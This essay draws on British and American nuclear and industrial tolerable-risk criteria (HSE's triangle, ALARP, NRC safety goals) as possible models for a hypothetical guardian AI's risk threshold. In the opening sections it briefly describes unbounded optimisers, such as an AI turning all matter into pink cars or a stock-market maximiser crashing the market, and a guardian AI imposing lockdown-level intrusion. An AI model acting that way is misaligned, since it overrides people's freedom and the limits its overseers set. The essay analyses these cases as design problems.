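# Tolerable-risk criteria from nuclear and industrial safety as models for a guardian AI's risk threshold

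## What is a guardian AI, and why would it need an acceptable level of risk?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI with a mandate to prevent catastrophes and do little else. The catastrophes might come from engineered diseases, new weapons or other AI systems. Writers on AI have discussed versions of the idea since about 2001, mostly as a way to keep humanity safe as still more powerful machines arrive.

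Any guardian would have to leave some risk in place, because no protective measure works perfectly and because stricter protection takes away more of people's privacy, freedom and other things they value. Somebody would therefore have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of nuclear reactors, chemical plants and workplaces have made such decisions for decades and have published figures for them. Whether those figures, or the reasoning behind them, would suit a guardian depends on what it would use them for.

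### The AI Nanny and the Sysop

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a program somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would receive information from surveillance systems across the world, control a large force of robots, and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. Its built-in goals would include blocking any technology that threatened its other goals, helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and ceding control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he called somewhat arbitrary. It would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance.

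Goertzel's case for building the Nanny has four empirical premises and one value judgement. The first premise is that technology will keep advancing whether or not anyone wants it to. The second and third are that, as it advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, and people become less able to spot them in time. The fourth is that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI with a predictably high chance of launching a good "Singularity", the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The value judgement is that permanently restraining technology would be undesirable, so the Nanny has a fixed term. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

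The Nanny's goals about disease and scarcity make it broader than a strict guardian, but the part of its design that deals with disaster comes close to one. Goertzel specified a system that picks whichever actions it calculates will best serve its goals, and he did not say how low a danger must be before the system could stop trying to reduce it. The inhibition against unpopular acts would hold the system back, but it depends on public opinion, which has no fixed relation to risk.

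Ten years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had described something stronger, a superintelligent "Sysop" (system operator) that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". The alternative he considered was a future in which many communities each live under their own superintelligent AI. With enough such AIs, he reasoned, one would eventually be an aggressor that swallows every community without impregnable defences. But if a community's defences were impregnable, no outsider could stop its rulers from torturing its inhabitants. He argued that a single underlying system could solve both problems by forbidding both acts. Yudkowsky denied that this had to mean meddling. Residents could do as they liked with their own matter, and would notice the system only when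 it refused a request to build a weapon against a neighbour.

Yudkowsky offered the Sysop as a guess at what a benevolent AI would choose, and he said the case for it would no longer hold if the predicted consequences turned out to be wrong. He now urges a global ban on superintelligence. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post, recounts this change of mind.

### Minimising and satisficing

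Let *a* be an intervention, meaning a whole policy that a guardian might adopt, from doing nothing to watching every laboratory on Earth. Let R(*a*) be the yearly risk of catastrophe that remains with *a* in place.

R(*a*) is a yearly probability: the chance that a specified event happens within one year. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives lightning as an example in a document that returns often in this subject, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised in 1992. Any one person in Britain has about a 1 in 10 million chance of dying that way each year. The period matters because small yearly chances accumulate. If the chance is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

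1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Over the AI Nanny's 200 years, the total risk is about 18 percent if *p* is 1 in 1,000 and about 2 percent if *p* is 1 in 10,000. Over unlimited time, the total approaches certainty for any fixed *p* above zero, which is the mathematical core of Yudkowsky's argument about drawing AIs one after another. A yearly risk can therefore be tolerable for a guardian with a fixed term but too high for a permanent one.

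Two decision rules are available to it.

- A minimiser chooses the *a* with the lowest R(*a*).
- A satisficer looks at every *a* for which R(*a*) ≤ θ, where θ (theta) is a fixed threshold, and takes the least intrusive of them.

The minimiser has no reason to stop, because one more camera or one more closed laboratory lowers R(*a*) by some tiny amount and it considers nothing else. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the toy example of an AI whose only aim is that at least one car be pink. It would convert all reachable matter into pink cars if that made it even slightly more probable that one car is pink. Jessica Taylor gives a more realistic example in an abstract reproduced in *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked. Her maximiser has the task of winning money on the stock market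 and no regard for whether it crashes the market. Both examples go wrong because of what the objective leaves out, and R(*a*) leaves out everything except catastrophe.

"Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for aiming for a good-enough result rather than the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough. A threshold alone does not produce this restraint because, as Arbital points out, a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success also meets a requirement of 0.95. Similarly, a world under total lockdown might easily satisfy R(*a*) ≤ θ. The satisficer's rule therefore depends on the words "least intrusive" as well as on the threshold, and it needs a measure of intrusion as well as a measure of risk.

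The other half is θ. If it is high, the guardian does not intervene even when people run a serious risk of disaster. As θ falls, fewer interventions qualify, until only the minimiser's choice is left and the two rules give the same answer. Below that point, no intervention qualifies. A threshold of zero is therefore useless. HSE likewise says that there is no such thing as "nil risk" in ordinary life, since even a person who stays at home may have a house fire.

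Insisting on zero risk can also lead to worse choices. Yudkowsky warned that people who regard all existential risks (risks to humanity's whole future) as equally unacceptable may prefer a gamble, with a 5 percent chance of no risk and a 95 percent chance of a 90 percent risk, to a definite 20 percent risk. The gamble carries an 85.5 percent chance of disaster, more than four times the 20 percent they turned down.

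The question is where θ comes from. Philosophers' disputes about satisficing suggest two kinds of answer. *We Are Optimizers*, a critique of satisficing, uses the case of someone selling a house who stops at a good enough price. She may stop because her time has better uses, in which case the threshold stands in for a larger calculation that weighs a higher price against those uses. Or she may stop because good enough is enough, even though the time saved serves no greater purpose. Industrial regulators have tried both kinds of threshold. For a guardian AI, the first kind requires someone to do the larger calculation, which includes putting a value on what the guardian's interventions take away. The second requires someone to justify θ without that calculation.

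### The risk left and the risk created

A threshold could apply to two different things. One is residual risk, the engineering term for the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. A guardian's residual risk, R(*a*), is the danger it fails to remove from the world. For the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods, residual risk is the chance that a freak tide overtops the barrier. According to HSE, the barrier's specification required that chance to be less than 1 in 1,000 a year.

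The other is the danger that the guardian itself creates. It might misread its goals, or its builders might hide an override in it. Goertzel conceded that the Nanny would not be free of risk. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw shortly after the system was switched on, with no way to undo the mistake. He thought an open, international and democratic project would make a hidden override less likely.

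The size of this second risk is disputed. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon hold that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly" AI, one that reliably stays benevolent. If they are right, Goertzel's fourth premise fails, and the stopgap is about as hard as the problem it was meant to give people time to solve. Goertzel answers objections of this type by arguing that the hardest part of Friendly AI is keeping goals stable while a system radically rewrites itself, which the Nanny does not do. That removes one problem but leaves the problem of stating the goals correctly in the first place, which he admitted has no perfect solution.

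A threshold on R(*a*) alone would not account for any of this. Suppose that the yearly risk of catastrophe without a guardian is 1 in 1,000, that the guardian cuts this to 1 in 100,000, and that the guardian itself has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The guardian would pass a threshold of 1 in 10,000 even though it doubled the total risk.

Industrial safety law fits the risk a guardian itself creates more naturally. HSE defines a duty holder, the party legally responsible for controlling a risk, as the person or organisation that creates it. A company that runs a chemical plant has such a duty towards its neighbours, and whoever switched on a guardian would be in a similar position towards everyone. When others produce the pandemics or hostile AI systems, a guardian is more like the Thames Barrier, which protects against floods it did not cause. The two risks are linked,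 though, because a more forceful intervention may well reduce the risk from others while increasing the risk the guardian creates. HSE similarly noted that public regulation in general can move a risk from one group to another or replace one kind of risk with another.

### Measuring the harm

A yearly probability doesn't show how many people an event would kill. The simplest measure that does include the death toll is expected deaths, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths. HSE put the yearly chance of an air crash in Britain killing 500 or more people at about 1 in 1,000. Assuming 500 deaths, that is half an expected death a year. According to the same document, electricity in the home killed 40 people a year.

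By that measure, household wiring is eighty times worse than the air crash, but few people would fear it more. HSE observed that the public takes one accident with many victims more seriously than the same number of deaths in separate accidents, partly because a large accident also disrupts society and raises questions about who was responsible. Regulators therefore keep two further measures separate.

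Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given hazard kills one specified or typical person. HSE put this risk at 1 in a million for a gas fire or explosion at home. The choice of person matters. A national average for hang-gliding deaths, for example, would be meaningless because almost nobody goes hang-gliding. Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. Chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths happened about once every four years worldwide.

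### Tolerable and acceptable

British regulators also distinguish tolerable risks from acceptable ones. In HSE's account, a tolerable risk is one that people live with for the sake of a benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly. They do not regard it as negligible, and they expect to keep it under review and reduce it further where they can. Road traffic, which killed over 5,000 people a year in Britain when HSE was writing, is a tolerable risk. People use the roads but stay cautious, and governments keep redesigning roads and passing laws to make them safer. An acceptable risk, such as lightning, is one that people will take more or less as it is.

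HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explicitly defines a tolerable risk as one that "society as a whole" is willing to live with. A risk can be tolerable in this sense even if some of the people exposed to it would refuse it if asked.

The distinction changes what θ means for a guardian. If θ marks an acceptable risk, the guardian may stop reducing the risk once it reaches θ. If θ marks the most risk that people will tolerate, the guardian must also keep reducing the risk below θ for as long as that is reasonably practicable (the British principle known as ALARP). A satisficer that used a regulator's upper limit as θ and stopped there would neglect this second duty.

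### Why engineering is a place to look

Few other fields have had to answer "how safe is safe enough?" in public and in figures. In Britain, Sir Frank Layfield, who led the planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE recalled that many experts at the time thought the subject too difficult for the public, and some said openly that most people only wanted to hear that there was no risk. HSE published its figures in 1988, then invited comments and printed them. A second inquiry examined the document closely, and HSE issued a revision in 1992. In 2001 HSE extended the framework from nuclear power to the full range of hazards at work. The framework is still in use, and HSE said in June 2025 that it was republishing it online and did not intend to change its principles.

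HSE's method is also open to inspection, since anyone who dislikes the answer can see which comparison produced it. HSE began with risks of death that people already run and put them on a scale. The annual risk is 1 in 100 for someone who spends five hours every weekend climbing rocks alone, 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining, and 1 in 10 million for lightning. HSE then asked where on that scale an industrial hazard should fall, given its benefits. A guardian's designers would have no ready-made scale like this, because every risk on HSE's list kills some people but leaves the rest of society intact.

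## What do individual risk limits and ALARP require?

HSE set two thresholds on its scale of everyday risks. It rules out activities above the upper threshold, whatever their benefits, and does not usually ask for further precautions below the lower one. Between the two, an operator may carry on only after making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Both thresholds have figures, but most decisions depend on ALARP, a legal duty with no risk figure of its own.

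### Where HSE drew the lines

HSE pictures the scheme as an upside-down triangle, with risk increasing towards the top. The top band is the unacceptable region, where an activity must stop unless its operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons for keeping it. The bottom band is the broadly acceptable region, where risks are as small as those people treat as trivial in daily life. In the tolerable region between them, people put up with risks for the sake of jobs, cheaper goods or an electricity supply. HSE expects operators there to assess the risk on the best available evidence, keep it ALARP, and review it periodically in case new knowledge or techniques allow a further reduction.

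The figures cover only the risk of death.

| Boundary | Who runs the risk | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable / tolerable | Workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable / tolerable | Members of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable / broadly acceptable | Both | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE describes these as guidelines to interpret with common sense. It adds that what people find tolerable may differ between societies, and between peace and war.

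The workers' limit of 1 in 1,000 a year matches the risk of death that HSE found among high-risk groups in industries such as mining. HSE regarded this risk as just tolerable for a substantial category of workers over a large part of a working life, and anything higher as unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups. Someone who worked at the limit for 40 years would have about a 4 percent chance of dying from the job. According to HSE, a British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year from any cause, so a job at the limit would roughly double his risk of dying that year.

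HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter than the limit for workers because other people impose the risk on the public "in the wider interest of society", while workers are at least paid for the risks they run. HSE had noticed that people want imposed risks to be much lower than the risks they choose. It presents the factor of ten as a judgement rather than a calculation. The resulting limit is close to the risk of dying on Britain's roads at the time, about 1 in 11,000 a year.

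HSE defends the lower line by comparing it with the background risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million raises that by one part in 10,000. People already accept that much risk or more when they use gas and electricity or travel by air. HSE also argues that many activities at this level prevent more deaths than they cause. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but it also lights and heats homes and runs life-support machines. This second argument would not support the same line for an equally small risk that brought no benefits.

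### Starr's attempt to find the limits in statistics

The American engineer Chauncey Starr looked for limits in the risks people already run before HSE did. In his 1969 *Science* paper, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", he assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies by trial and error. If so, engineers could work out that balance from accident and spending figures and apply it to newer technologies such as nuclear power.

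Starr measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure. He measured an activity's benefit as either the average amount that participants spent on it or the amount it added to their incomes. He plotted risk against benefit for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and skiing, which he classed as voluntary, and for involuntary exposures such as electric power. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He also found that accepted risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by about eight. He suggested that people use the risk of death from disease, about one death per million person-hours, as a yardstick for other risks. That is an annual risk of about 1 in 110, close to HSE's background figure.

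These conclusions depend on the assumption that people accept the risks they run. But people may run a risk because they don't know how large it is or can't afford to avoid it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents thought many of the existing risks were too high.

HSE uses everyday risks for comparison but does not draw Starr's inference from them. It warned that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from one hazard does not mean the same to everyone as the same chance from another, because people dread some hazards more and have more choice about some than others. It held that public discussion, representative institutions and the courts should decide whether to run a major risk. HSE's limits for workers and the public also differ by a factor of 10, whereas Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary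 risk was a factor of 1,000. Starr's method does not work for a guardian AI anyway, because the catastrophes in question have left no long record of deaths to which people could have adjusted their behaviour.

### Why the upper limits "rarely bite"

HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite", and the death rates it published in 2001 were far below those limits in most industries.

| Group | Yearly risk of death | How far below the limit |
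|---|---|---|
| Farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1999/2000 | 1 in 12,984 | 13 times |
| Mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, 1999/2000 | 1 in 14,564 | 15 times |
| Construction, 1999/2000 | 1 in 21,438 | 21 times |
| Services, 1999/2000 | 1 in 388,565 | 389 times |
| The public, from the use of gas, 1994/95 to 1998/99 | 1 in 1,510,000 | 151 times |

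These are averages for whole industries, and a small group doing the most dangerous jobs could still be near the limit. But HSE says the averages are well below the limit mainly because it set its limits for the activities that are hardest to control, in line with international agreements. An ordinary employer therefore stays far below them without much effort.

HSE also says that public concern often determines whether a risk is tolerable well before individual risk nears the limit. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked for proposals to license commercial providers of such activities. The consultation paper acknowledged that deaths had historically been rare and that regulators normally reserved licensing for hazards like explosives and nuclear plants. The public wanted licensing anyway, and it began in 1996. Similarly, the average risk from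 gas is below the broadly acceptable line, yet HSE took enforcement action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants, often young people, ran a higher risk than average. HSE also keeps a separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people at once.

The same risk can be allowed in one case and not in another, depending on what it would cost to avoid. When a council asks whether to allow new housing near a chemical plant, HSE in most cases advises against it if a hypothetical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the limit for the public. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for houses that do not yet exist costs relatively little, while making an existing plant safer for its neighbours may cost a great deal.

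### Equity, utility and technology

The triangle is based on three "pure" criteria that researchers identified in the work of safety, health and environmental regulators. HSE thinks each works well in some circumstances but fails as a universal rule.

An equity-based criterion rests on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and in practice it caps individual risk. The objection is that regulators who enforce a cap often have to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, which leads them to overestimate risks, alarm people without cause and impose costs out of proportion to the benefits.

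Under a utility-based criterion, the regulator puts a money value on the deaths and injuries that a precaution would prevent and compares it with the precaution's cost. The regulator can tilt the comparison towards safety by requiring the precaution unless its cost is much greater than the benefit. HSE sees two faults in this criterion. It leaves out ethical objections, such as the belief that some hazards are wrong to create at all. It also sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify exposing someone to almost any risk.

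A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls whatever the circumstances, so it often ignores cost. HSE's example is a furniture factory that would have to be as clean as one making medicines.

HSE's framework combines equity, utility and technology criteria. Equity governs the unacceptable region, where the cap applies. Utility predominates in the two regions below it, and technology enters everywhere through the requirement to follow good practice. The mix varies with the evidence. For chemicals with no identifiable safe level of exposure, HSE usually lacked the data to turn an exposure into a probability of death. It therefore based the cap on technology instead, setting it at the level employers could reasonably achieve in the work where exposure was hardest to control, and required them to go lower where they reasonably could.

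Each of the two decision rules for a guardian AI resembles one of these criteria used alone. A minimiser is an extreme version of the technology-based rule because it uses the most effective control regardless of what people lose by it. A satisficer with only a threshold θ applies a cap, as an equity-based regulator does, and does not compare benefits with losses when the risk is below it. British law adds that comparison through ALARP.

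### From a coal mine to the 1974 Act

The legal test behind ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. A miner had died in a rockfall on an unsupported underground roadway. A statute required mine owners to keep roadways secure, but gave them a defence if doing so was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that supporting every roadway would cost too much.

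In ruling against the Board, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only by showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must make this comparison before any accident happens.

Parliament used the same words in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and other people affected by the work "so far as is reasonably practicable". The nuclear industry and its regulators commonly call this duty "ALARP", according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), once a division of HSE, describes such duties as goal-based because they usually leave the duty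 holder free to choose how to meet them, unlike prescriptive duties such as a fixed limit on radiation dose. In a prosecution under the Act, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

Most duty holders do no calculations. They begin with "relevant good practice", the established standards for controlling a particular hazard, and HSE expects them to meet those standards regardless of their own risk estimates. They usually use a further risk assessment to decide what else to do only where no good practice exists or HSE thinks it inadequate. A guardian AI would have no established practice to begin from, so its designers would depend on the calculation from the start.

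### What a precaution is worth

The calculation needs a price for reducing risk. Economists call it the value of preventing a fatality, and HSE's 2001 document used about £1 million. It describes what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of a person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to lower their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent an average of one death. HSE doubled the figure for cancer, on the grounds that people would pay more to avoid dying that way.

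Let *v* be this value, *N* the number of people an accident would kill, *f* the yearly frequency that a precaution removes and *T* the number of years it lasts. The benefit of the precaution in lives is then

B = *v* × *N* × *f* × *T*

Injuries add similar terms with lower values. If the precaution costs C, the duty holder may refuse it only when

C > D × B

where D is the disproportion factor. With D equal to 1, this is an ordinary cost-benefit test. A higher D represents the word "gross" in Asquith's judgment.

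HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives the example of a chemical plant with a process that could explode. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for another 25 years, so the chance over that time is about 1 in 4,000. HSE asks how much the company should spend to remove the risk completely.

| Harm | Number of people | Value for each | Benefit over 25 years |
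|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, so it might be reasonably practicable for the company to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor. The example leaves out inflation and discounting (giving less weight to costs and benefits in later years).

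The sum is surprisingly low for an explosion that could kill 20 people and injure hundreds, because the explosion is so unlikely and because B rises only in proportion to the number of deaths. Twenty deaths in one explosion count the same as 20 accidents that kill one person each. Any extra weight for large accidents has to be included in D, and HSE has no formula for that. Evidence at the Sizewell B inquiry put D at up to 3 for workers, and at between 2 and 10 for the public depending on the level of risk.

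The value of preventing a fatality has risen since HSE wrote its example. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) describes a £100 million tunnel that protects some 300 bats from a railway. The railway's builders implicitly valued each bat at over £300,000, which the Taskforce puts at one sixth of the Treasury's figure for a human life, so the Treasury's figure is roughly £2 million. At that value, preventing the 20 deaths in HSE's example would be worth £10,000 instead of £6,684.

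A guardian AI could use the same inequality to decide when to stop reducing risk, if someone could put a value on C. In Asquith's test, C covers money, time and trouble. For a guardian's interventions, C would consist mainly of lost privacy and freedom, and British safety regulators publish no standard monetary values for those.

### The duty below one in a million

The 1974 Act contains no exemption for small risks, and HSE accepts that the duty to make any reasonably practicable reduction continues below the broadly acceptable line. If a measure costs £100 and would prevent £1,000 worth of harm, an employer must take it even when the risk is 1 in 10 million. For the regulator, the line marks the point at which asking for more is usually a poor use of inspectors' time.

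ONR has built the same distinction into its targets for nuclear sites. It sets Basic Safety Levels, which correspond to the upper boundary, and Basic Safety Objectives, which correspond to the lower one. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce shows how HSE's probabilities become doses of radiation. The unit is the millisievert (mSv), and on the standard assumption each one adds 0.005 percent to a person's lifetime chance of a fatal cancer, however low the dose. This is the "linear no-threshold" model. A risk of 1 in a million therefore corresponds to

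0.000001 ÷ 0.00005 = 0.02 mSv a year

which is ONR's objective for anyone living near a nuclear site in normal operation. By the same arithmetic, the legal limit of 20 mSv a year for workers corresponds to HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000. The public's legal limit of 1 mSv corresponds to 1 in 20,000, half the risk that HSE would tolerate.

ONR requires operators to do better than an objective if a higher standard is reasonably practicable. An operator may also be justified in stopping short of the objective if the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Inspectors stop asking for more at 0.02 mSv, but the operator's duty still depends on comparing costs and benefits.

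A guardian's designers would have to choose whether θ is a guide for its overseers or a limit on its own activity. If θ is a guide for overseers, they would stop pressing the guardian to do more once risk fell to θ, but the guardian would still have to take any easy precaution it could find. Using θ to limit the guardian's own activity would require a rule that ended its duty at θ, which British law does not have.

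### The complaint that ALARP only moves upwards

The Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, argues that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet in the nuclear industry, requiring ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible. In its account, regulators accept a new safety feature in the latest plant as evidence of current good practice. Designers of the next plant then treat the feature as compulsory, because adding it seems easier than arguing with an inspector, and they may add another of their own. Standards rise at each step even though the danger hasn't increased and nobody has compared the cost with the benefit.

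In one case, some ONR inspectors objected to the design of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which placed the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for that type. They cited a 30 cm lifting limit at the Sizewell B power station as good practice, even though the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative would have needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, which the Taskforce considers the right answer, but only after a good deal of extra time and expense.

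The same reactor got expensive air filters that cut the dose from its emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that limit is the public's 1 mSv, each exposed person avoided 0.0001 mSv, or a 1 in 200 million chance of a fatal cancer. At £2 million per fatality prevented, that reduction is worth one penny per person. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the filters would have been hard to justify unless a very large number of people received that dose.

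The Taskforce's brief was to speed up approvals, and its case studies do not show how common such decisions are. Its evidence about the targets is stronger. In 2006 ONR's predecessor lowered its dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although ONR acknowledges that the estimates of risk had not changed significantly. The public objective is now less than a hundredth of the 2.7 mSv that an average person in Britain receives each year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about 0.08 mSv, four times the annual objective.

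In its guidance to inspectors, HSE says it is a misunderstanding to think that ALARP means continually raising standards. It also tells them that a precaution does not become reasonably practicable just because a few companies have adopted it, and that they should wait until HSE has evaluated the practice and recognised it as good practice. If regulators and companies followed this guidance, it would break the chain the Taskforce describes.

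HSE does expect standards to rise in some circumstances. Its 2001 document recommends periodic reviews of good practice, since better knowledge or technology may justify a higher standard, and HSE expects risks to end up near or inside the broadly acceptable region. This follows from the inequality above, because C falls when a precaution becomes cheaper, and a measure that a company could once refuse then becomes compulsory. The effect would be much stronger for a guardian AI that kept finding cheaper ways to intervene, because ALARP would oblige it to use them.

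ONR defends its record with a 2024 survey, which received 150 responses and in which 72 percent of stakeholders agreed that it acts proportionately. The survey is weak evidence against the Taskforce, whose complaint is partly that companies do too much before any inspector asks.

The United States is considering a more drastic change to a similar rule. For 50 years, American nuclear operators have had to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a principle that ONR considers broadly equivalent to ALARP. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping the requirement. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that ALARA was a fair idea but in practice forced companies into increasingly stringent measures.

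### The Taskforce's proposals and the government's response

Three of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations, published in November 2025, would change how ALARP works. The government would decide what levels of risk are tolerable and broadly acceptable for nuclear power. The Taskforce argues that this is a judgement about what society values, and that regulators had set the levels because ministers had not. The government would then direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as already ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. This would largely remove the duty to reduce risks that are already that low. The Taskforce preferred this rebuttable presumption to a safe harbour, a fixed level at which the duty would be satisfied automatically.

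The Taskforce also recommended that regulators review all their numerical targets to match the new definitions and international standards. Its third recommendation would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". The Taskforce found the case law inconsistent. In an early formulation, the test was only whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk, and later judgments added "gross". In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), Lord Mance of the Supreme Court called the addition "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", and lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. In *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, Burges Salmon, a law firm that made a submission to the Taskforce on the issue, welcomed the recommendation as a way to give effect to Lord Mance's view.

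The new test would have no single disproportion factor. Duty holders would consider the type of hazard, its likelihood, the possible scale of harm, the cost and difficulty of the precaution, official guidance, and whether the precaution might prevent a desirable activity. If the result were a factor close to 1, the chemical company in HSE's example would have to spend about £9,300 instead of £93,000. The last consideration is the closest these proposals come to measuring intrusion, because it treats the loss of activities as a drawback of the precaution.

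The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but its detailed reply in March 2026, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), was more cautious on ALARP. The government promised an expert panel that would define HSE's terms for the nuclear industry by June 2026. The panel would also clarify what regulators expect below the broadly acceptable line, and the government would take further action if that proved insufficient. It ruled out any review of HSE's framework, the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold model. The Taskforce wanted to abolish the gross disproportion test, but the government said it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. It planned to consult by the summer and settle any changes by the end of 2026. How much the test changes will depend on how strict that definition is.

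The government also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, national security and the climate in its decisions. Under the existing rules, when a precaution would delay a reactor, inspectors cannot take into account the harm from the gas that power stations burn in the meantime. The Taskforce estimated that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year.

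Critics think the government has underestimated what its changes may sacrifice. The barristers' chambers 39 Essex, in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), asked how much the changes might reduce regulatory independence. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, writing in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), argued that the programme rests on assumption instead of evidence and plays down safety risks. Independence became a more pressing concern in the summer. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records a government decision to transfer sponsorship of the regulator from the work and pensions department to the energy department on 1 August. The Taskforce had declined to recommend a new parent department, partly because some people feared for ONR's independence under a ministry that promotes nuclear power.

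ONR has since published revised guidance on safety cases, the documents in which operators argue that their plants are safe enough. The revisions aim for clearer and more proportionate arguments without lower standards, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). The definitions on which the rest depends have taken longer. In late September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised clarifications, including those on the definition of risk, were more than 90 days late. In November the government still intended to finish the whole programme by the end of 2027, according to Bradstock's *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026).

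## How do nuclear safety goals turn a social judgement into a reactor target?

In Britain, an operator that refuses a precaution must show that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The United States partly reverses that burden for nuclear power. Once a reactor meets the legal minimum, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can usually order a further improvement only if it shows that the change would make the reactor substantially safer and be worth its cost. The NRC judges what is substantial by using targets for how often reactors may have serious accidents. Those targets come from its 1986 policy on how much risk a nuclear power station may add to the lives of people nearby.

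### Three Mile Island and the search for a number

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define the term. Early regulators relied on defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that a single failure does not release radioactive material, and on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about accidents. They did not quantify the remaining risk they accepted, and until 1975 they had no method for calculating it, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

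A government study of American reactors introduced probabilistic risk assessment that year. Analysts list the chains of events that could damage a reactor, estimate how likely each step is, and multiply the estimates along each chain. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions, and the operators then fail to restore cooling 1 time in 10. This chain damages the core once in 200,000 years on average. Adding the frequencies of all such chains gives the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) that seriously damage the fuel.

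In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling and part of its core melted. Two official inquiries told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. In 1980 the NRC's independent expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, proposed a trial set of figures. It treated choosing the figures as a mainly social and political task, separate from the technical task of estimating a reactor's risk.

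Like HSE's later triangle, the committee's scheme paired an upper limit with a lower goal. The committee based some of its figures on a comparison with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 cancer deaths in generating the same amount, and preferably fewer than two.

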